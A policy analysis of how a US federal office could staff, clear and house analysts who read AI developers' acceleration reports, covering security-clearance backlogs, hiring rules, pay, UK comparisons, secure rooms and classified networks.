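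The number of cases then began to rise, but the two documents for April to June 2026 disagree about how far. The Performance Accountability Council's main report gives 121,000, while its companion charts give "over 152K". Neither explains the difference. Most likely, the smaller number counts only people going through vetting for the first time, and the larger one also includes follow-up investigations from continuous vetting. Those investigations rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter, which would account for most of the 31,000 gap.

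The figures for September 2024 support this reading. The council's chart shows 259,000 cases at the end of that month, while DCSA officials cite about 290,000. According to a footnote, the chart leaves out reinvestigations and other case types, which averaged about a tenth of the total. A tenth of 290,000 is close to the difference. However, the main report also attributes the growth in its own smaller count to follow-up on alerts, which doesn't fit this reading. Still, the fairest comparison is probably between January's 98,000 and June's 121,000. Comparing 98,000 with 152,000, as the companion charts do, seems to mix two ways of counting and makes the rise look more than twice as large.

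Overbaugh's figures for fiscal 2025 add up to about 990,000 full investigations finished by DCSA, or some 2,700 a day. At that pace, DCSA would need about a week to finish the 20,000 first-time cases added between March and June, so the average wait would grow by about that much. The wait for Top Secret investigations might grow by more, because they take more work.

Average times were still falling in June, because they cover finished cases and so mostly reflect the shorter queue those cases joined months earlier. The Performance Accountability Council expects the larger backlog to slow investigations in the coming quarters, though its forecasts have been wrong before. In its previous report, it expected the backlog to fall below 100,000 by the end of September 2026, but the backlog grew by a fifth in the next three months.

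Budget disputes in Congress can also stop new requests for clearance investigations. When Congress failed to pass a budget in October 2025, DCSA (2025) announced that its office for contractors could not submit new requests until funding returned. The lapse lasted six weeks, so a developer that nominated its engineers on October 1 would have lost all of that time before anyone began work on their files.

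### How far to trust the figures

Officials have published waiting times for years, and many of the figures were wrong. GAO checked the data that seven agencies, including DCSA, the Energy Department and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, had sent to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for April to June 2024. Its auditors recalculated the statistics from individual case records and compared the results with the reported figures. Of 305 statistics, 63% were inaccurate or incomplete.

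The intelligence office pays particular attention to statistics on waiting times. GAO checked 42 of these statistics and found 36 inaccurate, with errors ranging from 1% to 63%. One mistake by DCSA caused 30 of the 36 errors. The rules required agencies to exclude the 10% of cases that took longest from start to finish, then calculate every average from the remaining cases. DCSA instead excluded the slowest 10% separately for each phase.

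In an invented example with ten applicants, nine take 20 days to get through the first phase and one takes 90 but then moves quickly. One of the nine has a slow investigation and finishes last overall. Under the rules, DCSA should drop only that person, which leaves eight people at 20 days and one at 90, an average of about 28 days for the first phase. DCSA's method also dropped the 90-day case from that phase, which produced an average of 20. The audit includes a similar real case at the General Services Administration, where the official average for the first phase was 28 days and the correct one was 36.

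The method removed slow cases from each phase separately, which always made the phases look shorter than they were. DCSA used it from fiscal 2020 to 2024, and officials put the results in public progress reports. Relying on it, the intelligence office wrongly concluded that the Defense Department had met a target for contractors. DCSA agreed with the finding and told GAO that it had corrected the method starting in October 2024.

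GAO did not choose its seven agencies at random, so the 86% error rate can't be applied to every agency's figures. But the seven account for over 90% of people with clearances, and DCSA's mistake affected the timing figures for 95% of completed clearances. The figures may also be less accurate than GAO found, because it could check only the calculations. If an agency had entered the wrong dates in its case records, a statistic correctly calculated from them would still have counted as accurate.

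The official measure for the first phase began only when the applicant submitted the questionnaire, so it left out three to ten days for filling it in and another two to five for anyone who had to correct it. The intelligence office said that a new measure, due in fiscal 2026, would include those days.

Figures since October 2024 should be more reliable, but they are still being revised. In its report for January to March 2026, the Performance Accountability Council gave an average of 57 days for Top Secret-level investigations at the end of the quarter, based on the fastest 90%. Its next report gives 90 days for the same quarter and measure. The first figure may cover only the final weeks, when times were falling fast. Comparing the original 57 with the newer figure of 67 would suggest that investigations had slowed, but the council's corrected series shows them getting faster. Over a longer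 period, however, GAO found in 2026 that average times for first-time Top Secret clearances had risen steadily from fiscal 2022 to 2025.

### Twenty new hires

A new federal office hires 20 analysts to work on acceleration reports, all in posts that require Top Secret clearance. They start work after 24 days, on the basis of a preliminary determination, and receive their clearances after 148. Each goes 124 days after starting without access to classified material, a total of 2,480 person-days, or almost seven years.

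New staff waiting for clearance can read the CUI reports, send questions to the developers and build the tools for checking the next batch, but they can't work on the table that compares the developers with one another. The gap of 124 days is longer than a reporting quarter, so an office that recruits all its staff in the month the first reports arrive will receive the second batch before any of them can compare the two at Secret level.

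The sum assumes that both clocks start on the same day, which agencies may not measure consistently. It also uses an average without the slowest tenth of cases, so two of the 20 would probably wait much longer. Other staffing plans change the total considerably:

| Staffing plan | Person-days between starting work and clearance |
|---|---|
| All 20 in Top Secret posts | 2,480 |
| 5 in Top Secret posts, 15 in Secret posts | 1,730 |
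| 5 arrive with Top Secret clearances, 15 wait for them | 1,860 |
| All 20 in Top Secret posts, if the government met its 75-day goal | 1,020 |
| All 20 are contractors' employees, cleared in 243 days | 4,380 |

The second row uses 11 days for a preliminary determination for moderate-risk posts and 85 days for a Secret clearance. This plan is the easiest change an office can make on its own. Managers must decide before they advertise which five people will work with intelligence, and accept that the other 15 can't stand in for them. In the last row, contractors can start unclassified work after the same 24 days, but the row uses an average over all cases, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

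### What shortens the wait, and what each shortcut risks

Hiring people who already have clearances saves the most time per person. However, most of them have spent their careers in the military, intelligence agencies or defence companies, and few have trained large AI models. An office that recruits only from this pool may misread some of the files it is cleared to see. The office also relies on another agency's judgement of each person, which may be years old. Continuous vetting should reveal an arrest or a large debt since then, but is less likely to reveal a close friendship with somebody at one of the developers.

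Reducing errors on application forms saves little time overall. With 2.9% of packages rejected and 12.5 days lost on each, a typical group of 20 hires loses about seven person-days out of 2,480. An inexperienced office could do worse. Officials at the US Agency for International Development told GAO that they found errors in half of all applications, against 5% at DCSA. Even at that rate, correcting ten forms at two to five days each adds at most 50 person-days. Helping applicants with the form is still worth doing, since it takes little effort and a rejected form delays the applicant by almost two weeks. But a helper who encourages an applicant to leave out an awkward foreign contact does harm, because investigators may treat the omission as dishonesty, which is harder to excuse than the contact.

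An office can also start earlier by sending the questionnaire with a conditional job offer. Some candidates will take other jobs while they wait, and the government will have investigated them for nothing. But long waits drive people away in any case, and the Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting. Larger agencies have the same trouble. The cybersecurity agency CISA had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

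DCSA is also trying to speed up the work. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June, in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, that an agency official described using AI to make very small decisions and pass them up to a person. The average high-risk case still took 82 days to investigate that quarter. The government already settles some simpler cases by automated rules, and 39 of a planned 68 agencies use the service. A badly drawn rule would repeat the same mistake in every case it applies to, while a careless adjudicator would make it only in some. The new computer system meant to join all these steps is due to be finished in fiscal 2028.

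Interim access would remove most of the waiting for Secret material in the example. If all 20 analysts received interim Secret clearances on the day they started, they could read the ordinary Secret entries at once and would wait only for Top Secret access. But the agency would then be showing its most useful comparisons to people whose investigations were unfinished.

At a 98% approval rate, each of the 20 has roughly a 2% chance of refusal, so the chance that at least one is refused is 1 − 0.98^20, or about one in three. The 98% includes people who have held clearances for years, so first-time applicants may be refused more often, though the early checks should catch some obvious problems. Most refusals are for things like debts or undisclosed foreign ties and don't mean the person is a spy. A patient spy with clean records could also pass the full investigation. But someone refused on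 day 148 will have had four months with the addendum and will still remember what they read.

Removing someone who is already at their desk can also be slow. Newhouse (2026), in *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*, reported on an inspector general's finding at the Department of Homeland Security. The department disputed the finding, saying it was incorrect to suggest that these employees had held national security positions for years without proper vetting. Whoever is right, an office that grants interim access should decide beforehand who can suspend it, and how fast. It could also let interim holders see the Secret entries for only one developer each and keep the cross-company ranking for those with final clearances, so that an analyst who failed the investigation would leave knowing the secrets of one company instead of four.

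## Hiring technical experts who can be cleared

The clearance figures cover only people who are eligible and have applied, so they leave out many of those best able to judge an acceleration report. Some are foreign citizens, whom the government can rarely clear. Others would have to take a large pay cut, sell their shares and let investigators ask about their relatives and drug use.

### What an analyst has to know

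If a developer reports that the share of its inference going to internal models rose from 22% to 31% in a quarter, its agents may have taken over experiments that people used to run. Or it may have started using models to write training data in bulk, which takes a lot of computing but doesn't change who does the research. An analyst who has worked on a large training project would probably know which further figures to ask for, while one who has only read about such projects might accept whatever explanation the company offered.

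Few organisations train models at the scale that reporting rules cover, so most people with experience of it work, or recently worked, for a developer that would have to file reports. An office that wants to hire them has to recruit mostly from the companies that report to it.

### The citizenship rule

Executive Order 12968, signed in 1995, restricts clearances to US citizens, with naturalised citizens equally eligible. An agency with a compelling reason can give a foreigner with special expertise limited access to classified information for one specific project. But it may show that person only what the government could release to their home country, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. For contractors' staff, this access can go no higher than Secret and excludes intelligence and nuclear restricted data.

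Under this exception, a British researcher might be allowed to read an entry about a model's score on a classified hacking test, if the government was willing to share the score with Britain. A Chinese citizen would have almost no chance, because the government releases almost nothing classified to China. Neither could work on a comparison that drew on intelligence sources.

Unclassified federal jobs are mostly closed to foreigners too. Another executive order reserves the competitive civil service for citizens unless no qualified citizen is available, and annual spending laws restrict which foreigners an agency may pay.

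These rules exclude a large part of the field. MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, looked up where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had earned their first degrees. Among the 2022 authors working at US institutions, 38% had studied in China and 37% in the United States, compared with 27% and 31% in 2019. The country of a first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, since some foreigners go to college in America and many graduates of Chinese universities have since become US citizens. Conference authors are also a different group from the engineers who run large training projects. Still, an office that could hire only people with US first degrees would have little more than a third of these researchers to choose from.

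The pool of citizens should grow as foreign researchers settle in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traced 100 of the Chinese-educated researchers who were at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. But an immigrant usually has to hold permanent residence for five years before applying for citizenship, and people born in India and China wait longest for permanent residence. A foreign researcher who finishes a doctorate this year may not be eligible for a clearance until well into the 2030s.

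### Foreign contacts, drugs and shares

Adjudicators assess citizens' applications against the national adjudicative guidelines, whose current version took effect in June 2017. The guidelines cover 13 subjects, from allegiance to the misuse of computers, and set out what raises a doubt on each and what can settle it. The adjudicator weighs the whole person and must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

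Foreign influence is probably the clearance criterion that causes AI researchers the most trouble. The adjudicator asks whether a foreign government could put pressure on the applicant through a relative, a friend or property abroad. The answer depends heavily on the country, so parents in Beijing weigh far more than a college friend in Toronto. The questionnaire asks about foreigners with whom the applicant has had close or continuing contact in the past seven years. Someone who has spent those years in a laboratory where half the staff were foreign citizens may have dozens of names to consider, and investigators may follow up on any of them. Dual citizenship alone doesn't disqualify an applicant.

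Federal law forbids agencies to clear anyone who currently uses drugs illegally. That includes people who use marijuana recreationally in California, where state law allows it. Past use is easier to excuse if it was long ago or rare, or if the applicant signs a statement promising to abstain. In 2021 the Director of National Intelligence told agencies that past recreational marijuana use was relevant but not decisive, and encouraged them to advise applicants to stop once they sign the security questionnaire. An office recruiting in San Francisco should state the rule in its job advertisements, since a candidate who learns it only at the interview may have used marijuana recently enough to complicate a clearance.

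The guideline on finances is about debts and unexplained wealth. A large holding in an American AI company wouldn't normally prevent a clearance if the applicant can show how they acquired it. Shares in a foreign start-up, however, could raise questions about foreign influence.

Shares are a much bigger obstacle under the criminal law on conflicts of interest, which bars federal employees from working on matters that would affect their own finances, whether or not they have a clearance. The law exempts only up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares. Federal ethics rules also generally bar new employees for a year from matters in which their former employer is a party, unless the agency authorises an exception.

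A hypothetical engineer leaves an AI developer with $3 million in shares and another $2 million that the company has promised but not yet handed over. The engineer normally forfeits the $2 million by leaving. Anyone who keeps the shares has to stay out of comparisons between companies, which are much of the job, so the engineer has to sell them. The government can issue a certificate that postpones the capital gains tax if the money goes into permitted investments such as Treasury bonds or diversified funds. For the next four quarters, somebody else reads the reports from the engineer's former company, the only one the engineer knows well.

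The 98% approval rate for clearances covers only people who went through the process. Nobody counts the researchers who stayed in their current jobs after looking at the questionnaire or the ethics rules.

### The pay gap

The ordinary federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year in 2026. In 2025, Anthropic advertised research engineer posts at about $315,000 to $560,000, before shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that year that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive accused him of exaggerating. An office reading quarterly reports can do without the people who attract such offers, but it needs a few engineers in Anthropic's range, who would lose between a third and two thirds of their salary even at the top of the federal scale.

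### Staffing at CAISSI, the Tech Force and CISA

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, is the most obvious federal body to receive acceleration reports. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Fist and colleagues want Congress to give it at least $84 million and 184 staff, or about $457,000 a person, which presumably has to cover computing and testing as well as salaries. At that rate, the current budget would support about 22 people across all of CAISSI's work.

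The unit has also lost staff and leaders. In April the government hired a director and fired that person within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of CAISSI's parent institute has been acting director since. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

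Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had also asked CAISSI to report to it informally. Critics fear this could soften the unit's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring more money. Either way, a recruit can't be sure who will be in charge by the time a clearance comes through. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, and the chance to publish is one of the few attractions a public body can offer a researcher who could earn more elsewhere.

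The Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025, places early-career technologists in agencies for two years. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, the programme had brought in just 10 people when the June 2026 order on AI told OPM to use it to expand cyber hiring within 60 days. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that the programme had hired roughly 200 people by May, so about 190 had not yet started. About 60 were at work in June and about 500 in mid-November, half the target of 1,000 for the first group. The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed slow onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, blamed the preference that veterans get in hiring, and was put on temporary leave after the remark.

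The rise to 500 shows that the government can recruit young engineers quickly once the process is running. But two years is a short appointment for someone who needs a Top Secret clearance, because at the average waiting times the analyst would be unable to open classified files for about a sixth of it. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports on a House bill that would let technology fellows move into permanent jobs more quickly. If Congress passes it, agencies would have longer to benefit from each clearance.

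CISA's experience shows how hard it is to rebuild after cuts. Its workforce fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 at the last published count, and then fell further during a shutdown of its parent department, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The homeland security secretary wants to recruit about 600 people over a year or so, while the administration's 2027 budget proposes cutting nearly 900 more posts. About 250 recruits were awaiting clearance in September, well short of the 600. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that the agency's priorities for new staff include its overworked support offices, whose work includes handling security clearances. An agency that cuts those offices first will take longer to replace its other staff.

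### How the United Kingdom hires

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's UK counterpart, matches the depth of vetting to each job, and not every post needs national security vetting. It can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsors their visas, according to UK AISI's *Careers* page. The levels in the table come from the UK government's *National security vetting* (2024), and the jobs come from three UK AISI advertisements, *Misuse Red Team*, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* and *Research Scientist*.

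| Level | What the person may see | Main checks | Job at the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard (BPSS) | Official material; Secret only exceptionally and under supervision | Identity, right to work, employment, unspent convictions | Researcher who attacks AI models' safeguards |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Material valuable to terrorists | Adds a questionnaire, all convictions and Security Service (MI5) records | Preferred, not required, for the same researcher |
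| Security Check (SC) | Secret regularly; Top Secret occasionally and under supervision | Adds credit and financial history | Engineer who secures the institute's systems |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Top Secret regularly | Adds a full review of finances and interviews with the applicant and referees | Scientist working on chemical and biological risks |

A researcher who has just arrived from abroad can therefore start on the baseline standard, but usually needs at least two years' residence for SC and ten for DV. The advertisement for the security engineer requires five years, so the rule seems to vary by post.

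The baseline check takes weeks or less and DV can take over six months, according to *Government security vetting*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that the service met its 95-day target for only 7% of DV cases in April 2022, and its 25-day target for only 15% of CTC and SC cases that September. A minister told Parliament in November 2025 that the service was now meeting all its targets (Parallel Parliament, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, 2025). But the government refuses to publish detailed waiting times because, the same minister said, they could help an adversary (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026). The United States publishes its delays every quarter, but without detailed British figures an outsider can't tell which country is now faster.

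AISI adds a "technical allowance" to a civil service salary, and most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base, so the allowance costs less than an equal rise in base salary. Twenty researchers on £105,000 each would cost about £2.5 million a year, including pensions. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a post at £45,505 to £51,465 for someone eligible for DV, the most intrusive check. A researcher can thus earn more in an AISI job that needs only the baseline check than in a job elsewhere that needs DV.

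Higher pay doesn't guarantee that people stay. The institute's careers page describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director.

### What an American office could do

Paying more is the most direct remedy. With OPM's approval, an agency can pay a critical post up to about $250,000. Paying 20 analysts that much instead of the ordinary maximum would cost around $1.1 million more a year, a tenth of CAISI's budget, and they would still earn less than the bottom of Anthropic's 2025 pay range. The raise might persuade someone who already wanted the job, but it is unlikely to attract anyone who didn't.

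OPM can also permit direct hiring, which lets an agency skip the ranking of candidates and veterans' preference. This costs almost nothing and would address Waterman's complaint. The objections are that Congress gave veterans that preference deliberately, and that fewer steps make it easier for a manager to hire a friend. Direct hiring also does not shorten vetting.

Secondments bring in people who wouldn't take a permanent government job. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, states and some non-profits lend staff to a federal agency for up to two years, extendable to four. The agency and the lender agree who pays, so the agency may have to match a professor's salary but not a company's. Companies can't lend staff under this law, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest but also excludes most of the people with recent experience of large training projects.

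Fist and colleagues suggest placing CAISSI staff inside the AI companies, where they could learn about major research projects directly. The extra cost could be small. But an official who spends a year among a company's engineers may come to see its problems as they do, or want a job there. The office should therefore probably rotate staff between companies and have someone else judge the reports.

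Federally funded research centres already have cleared staff. The Federation of American Scientists names centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University, as well as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as candidates to assess the government's AI benchmark. The Commerce Department wouldn't need to use a Pentagon centre, because its standards institute, CAISI's parent, already sponsors a cybersecurity centre that MITRE operates. An office could have such a centre do classified comparisons while its own recruits wait for clearance. Apart from the added time and cost, the main doubt is whether the centre's staff, however good at cybersecurity, know enough about how a frontier developer runs its research.

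A small group of cleared staff working with uncleared experts suits the split between CUI reports and a Secret addendum. If only five of 20 analysts need Top Secret, the total wait between starting work and being cleared falls from 2,480 person-days to 620. The other 15 read the companies' own figures, and the office can hire some of them as part-time outside advisers. These advisers could include foreign citizens under contract, unless the agency has marked the CUI to exclude them.

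The main weakness of this arrangement is that the outside advisers can't see classified information that would change their minds. An adviser might call a jump in research speed implausible without knowing that intelligence reports describe the same jump abroad. The cleared staff also have to be careful with their questions, since asking whether a particular foreign laboratory could have reached a particular score may reveal classified information. Neither problem seems serious enough to abandon the arrangement, because without it, often nobody competent reads the report.

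Copying the UK institute more closely would mean hiring foreigners as employees for unclassified work, which would probably need an excepted hiring authority and a change in the spending laws. Their salaries would cost about as much as any others. The security objection is serious, though, because the UK's baseline check doesn't include intelligence records, and an unclassified acceleration report could still describe how a developer's monitoring works. An office could set its own vetting standard, stricter than a criminal-record check but less strict than a clearance. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda drawn from interviews and a workshop with industry and government experts, lists vetting adapted to sensitive AI capabilities as a priority, though not as one of the ten that the experts rated most important.

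### People who move between the office and the companies

All of these remedies bring in people who may later work for a developer. The government also gets some of its expertise from people moving the other way, and the UK institute advertises that its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The risk is that an analyst who has read four companies' reports will join one of them knowing what the other three reported.

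US law covers this only in part. Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter involving particular parties that they worked on personally and substantially in office, but they can advise the company behind the scenes. An analyst who is negotiating for a job with a developer must stop working on matters that affect its finances. The nondisclosure agreement for classified information lasts for life. Protection is weaker for CUI reports, because the Trade Secrets Act applies to federal officers and employees and may not reach someone who has resigned. The office should have every reader, including outside advisers, sign a confidentiality agreement that continues after they leave.

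A ban on joining any developer for two years would protect the reports better, but it would deter the people the office is trying to hire, especially young engineers on two-year appointments. A six-month gap may be enough for most of the contents, because figures on computing and research speed go out of date within months and would lose much of their value to a new employer. Someone would have to pay the analyst during the gap, at a cost of up to about $100,000 for a person at the top of the ordinary pay scale, and Congress would probably have to authorise it. A cheaper option is to take analysts off company reports as soon as they say they are leaving, but they could still use what they had already read.

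## Secure rooms and protected networks

Even with a clearance, an analyst can't read the Secret addendum at an ordinary desk. The office needs a place to lock it up and a computer approved to display it. The cost depends mostly on whether the repository holds any SCI, information drawn from intelligence sources. Without SCI, an approved safe and a Secret terminal in a well-built room are enough. If the repository holds even one SCI document, the office has to build or borrow a SCIF.

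### Rooms for Secret material

eCFR's *Safeguarding*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations, contains the storage rules. An office can keep Secret papers without an alarm or guard in a safe of a type approved by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing and property agency. Such a safe costs a few thousand dollars and would hold many years of quarterly addenda.

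Top Secret papers can go in the same safe if the office adds one of three protections. A cleared employee can check the safe every two hours, or an alarm can bring responders within 15 minutes. The office can also rely on "security in depth", meaning outer layers such as a guarded compound or a controlled lobby, as long as the safe has a lock of a specified high grade.

If papers or computers stay out overnight, the room must protect them as a safe would. eCFR's *Open storage areas* requires walls, floor and ceiling that are permanently joined and would show signs of a break-in. The entrance needs a solid door with an approved combination lock. Windows need coverings, and those within 18 feet of the ground normally need protection against forced entry. Many ordinary offices would fail because their walls stop at the ceiling tiles, so an intruder could climb over.

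| Material | Where the office keeps it | Extra protection |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Approved safe | None |
| Secret | Open-storage room | Security in depth, plus a check every four hours or an alarm with responders within 30 minutes |
| Top Secret | Approved safe | A check every two hours, an alarm with responders within 15 minutes, or security in depth with a high-grade lock |
| Top Secret | Open-storage room | An alarm, with responders within 15 minutes if there is security in depth and five if there isn't |

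For a Secret room, an alarm is cheaper than the four-hourly checks, provided that someone nearby can respond to it. If the office closes from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. and at weekends, somebody with a Secret clearance has to make 27 checks a week, 15 of them between Friday evening and Monday morning.

Computers make an open-storage room hard to avoid. A secure room containing equipment for SIPRNet, the Defense Department's Secret network, needs the same checks or alarm as one containing papers, according to a department checklist reproduced by STIG Viewer's *Information Security (INFOSEC)* (2026). Under another item on the checklist, also on STIG Viewer, inspectors must confirm that staff guard or lock up SIPRNet equipment and removable media whenever no authorised person is watching them, and a failure falls in the most serious category. An office with one or two terminals can use laptops or removable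 hard drives and put them in the safe each evening, but in an office with 20 analysts somebody will forget sooner or later.

### What a SCIF requires

The Intelligence Community's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), or Directive 705, governs rooms for SCI and sets uniform requirements so that agencies can use one another's rooms. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the construction details.

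Every SCIF has an accrediting official, who must approve the design concept, the construction security plan and the final design before construction starts. The specifications advise involving the official before the office orders materials or signs contracts. An office that hires a builder first may have to pay to rebuild some of the walls. The official also considers who occupies the rest of the building and the buildings next door, which could be the hardest question to answer in a shared office tower.

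The suggested standard wall has one layer of five-eighths-inch plasterboard on the outside and two on the inside. Builders stagger the seams of the inner layers, pack the cavity with sound-absorbing material and seal the wall where it meets the floor and ceiling slabs. If staff will leave SCI out overnight and the building has no security in depth, the wall also needs steel mesh or plywood. The floor and ceiling have to meet the same standard as the walls.

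This wall mainly protects against eavesdropping. It meets a sound rating at which a person outside might faintly hear loud speech but couldn't make out the words. Rooms with loudspeakers or video conferences need a higher rating. Pipes and ducts can carry voices past a good wall, so the specifications require as few openings as possible, and bars or grilles across most ducts larger than 96 square inches, with an inspection hatch. Electronic equipment also leaks radio signals that a nearby receiver could pick up, so a specialist reviews the plans and may recommend foil shielding inside the walls.

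A SCIF has one main entrance, with a combination lock and an access control device such as a card reader. Alarms cover every outside door, and emergency exits stay alarmed around the clock. If staff lock all SCI in safes before leaving, responders must be able to arrive within 15 minutes. If they leave SCI out, the limit drops to five minutes unless the building has security in depth.

Staff leave phones outside secure rooms because a hacked phone can record conversations and transmit them through plasterboard walls. Smart watches and wireless earphones raise the same problem, and a hearing aid with Bluetooth may need individual approval. An office should ask recruits about these devices before their first day.

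Someone could plant a listening device in a secure room during construction, so the specifications recommend using US companies with US citizens as workers, and the site security manager inspects the site throughout the project. After accreditation, the eCFR normally limits further inspections to one a year unless the room, its use or its owner changes.

### Costs, build times and cheaper rooms

The government doesn't appear to publish an average cost for SCIFs, and the documented cases vary widely in cost. In 2018 GAO found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken the law by spending about $43,000 on a soundproof phone booth for its administrator without first notifying Congress. The booth, which was never an accredited SCIF, cost about $24,600, and most of the rest went to preparing the space around it. The White House spent about $50 million on rebuilding its Situation Room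 complex in 2023, or roughly $9,000 a square foot, but that project included digging out extra space under the West Wing.

Neither is a good guide to an ordinary reading room. Construction firms commonly quote between $350 and $1,000 a square foot, so a 1,000-square-foot SCIF with a small meeting room would cost between $350,000 and $1 million, or up to a tenth of CAISI's annual budget. Firms usually allow six months to a year or more from design to accreditation. These figures come from firms that sell SCIFs, and they often leave out network equipment, guards and ongoing alarm monitoring.

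Borrowing a room avoids most of this. Under eCFR, once one agency has approved a space for classified work, other agencies that want to use it at the same level must accept the approval without demanding upgrades, unless the original approval included a waiver. The two agencies still need an agreement on who may enter and when. The main drawback is that the host may cancel a booking when its own work is urgent.

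An office can also take over a SCIF that someone else has closed. According to *ICS 705-2*, the intelligence community's accreditation standard, a SCIF that has been closed for less than a year and kept under Secret-level control may be reaccredited once under the original standards, after an inspection and a document review. An office that learns that a contractor is giving up such a space should therefore move quickly.

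Prefabricated units arrive with their walls, door and sound insulation already built, so they can shorten the work on site. But the National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers' claims that their units are ready for accreditation may not be accurate. The accrediting official has to approve each unit at its installed location. An office should make part of the payment depend on that approval.

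The cheapest arrangement is probably a temporary secure working area, a room where cleared people may handle or discuss SCI for less than 40 hours a month under an accreditation that lasts up to 12 months. It needs no special construction, although the sound rules apply if people will talk about SCI there, and the official may require an alarm or a search for listening devices. Nobody may store SCI in the room, so a courier has to bring the papers and take them away. The 40-hour limit would cover a few days of meetings after each quarterly report, but not the work of an analyst who reads intelligence every day.

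### The distance to San Francisco

Most of the federal officials who would read acceleration reports work around Washington, while Anthropic and OpenAI are headquartered in San Francisco, about 2,400 miles away. Suppose an office in Washington meets two cleared engineers from each of four California developers every quarter. If the engineers travel, they make 32 round trips a year, each taking about two working days because of the flights. If two officials instead visit all four companies in one week each quarter, they make eight round trips a year.

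The officials would need a secure room in or near San Francisco. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and routinely handles SCI, is less than an hour's drive from the city without traffic. San Francisco also has a fusion centre, an office where federal, state and local agencies share information on threats. An agreement with either one could save the office from building its own room, although Livermore also needs its rooms for its own work.

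A developer with a facility clearance could keep its own copy of Secret material that isn't SCI. Under the eCFR, contractors follow the same storage rules as agencies, so a safe in San Francisco would be enough. The regulations also allow the agency to send Secret papers by registered mail in two sealed layers, with no classification markings on the outside. The developer's engineers could then read about an unfixed weakness in their monitoring without leaving the city. But the material could then be stolen from a second place, and the government shouldn't send the parts about other companies at all.

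### The unclassified system

Most of the repository is controlled unclassified information (CUI) and sits on an unclassified computer system. Agencies rate each system by how much harm would follow if an unauthorized person read or altered its information or blocked access to it. A "high" rating means the harm could be severe or catastrophic. CUI generally needs at least a "moderate" rating for confidentiality.

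The rating determines the security measures. NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets a baseline of 287 measures for systems rated moderate and 370 for those rated high. One of the extra measures is to keep access logs on separate equipment, which makes it much harder for an intruder who takes over the repository to erase the evidence of which reports they copied. The high baseline seems right for a system that holds several competitors' monitoring details, though a small office that could implement 287 measures properly may implement 370 badly.

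The office doesn't have to build all this itself. Under FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services, a company can show that its service meets a baseline, and agencies can then reuse the evidence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell services approved at FedRAMP's high level. But Google would also be filing acceleration reports, Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI. An office that rents from any of them should keep the encryption keys itself, in equipment that the cloud company can't open, and have the access logs sent to a different supplier.

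An office that rents an approved cloud service still needs an authorization to operate, which is an official's signed acceptance of the remaining security risk. The office rates its system, chooses and installs security measures, and has independent assessors test them. The assessors list what failed, and the office writes a dated plan for fixing it. A senior official responsible for the consequences then decides whether to sign. The official can also allow operation for a limited period, on condition that particular repairs are made first.

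This approval often takes six months to a year, mostly spent writing documents and waiting for assessors. In 2018, 18F, a digital-services team at GSA that the Trump administration has since closed, reported cutting the process for its own projects from more than six months to under 30 days. Those were fairly small web systems built on a cloud platform that already had approval. A repository is simple enough to use some of the same approach, but its contents are much more attractive to thieves, so officials have good reason to want slower testing.

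An office that needs six months to set up an approved system, and starts when the first reports are due, will receive two rounds of reports before the system is ready. In the meantime, it will probably keep them in email.

### Networks for classified material

An agency that joins a classified network must secure its own equipment, get it authorized, and then get permission to connect from the network's operator.

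| Network | Highest material | Who runs it | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified system at the high baseline | CUI | The receiving agency, often on a rented cloud | Staff whose work requires it, without a clearance |
| Homeland Secure Data Network (HSDN) | Secret | Department of Homeland Security | Cleared staff in civilian agencies and state fusion centres |
| SIPRNet | Secret | Defense Department | Cleared military staff, other approved agencies, and contractors with a military sponsor |
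| JWICS | Top Secret and SCI | Defense Intelligence Agency | People with Top Secret clearance and SCI approval, working in a SCIF |

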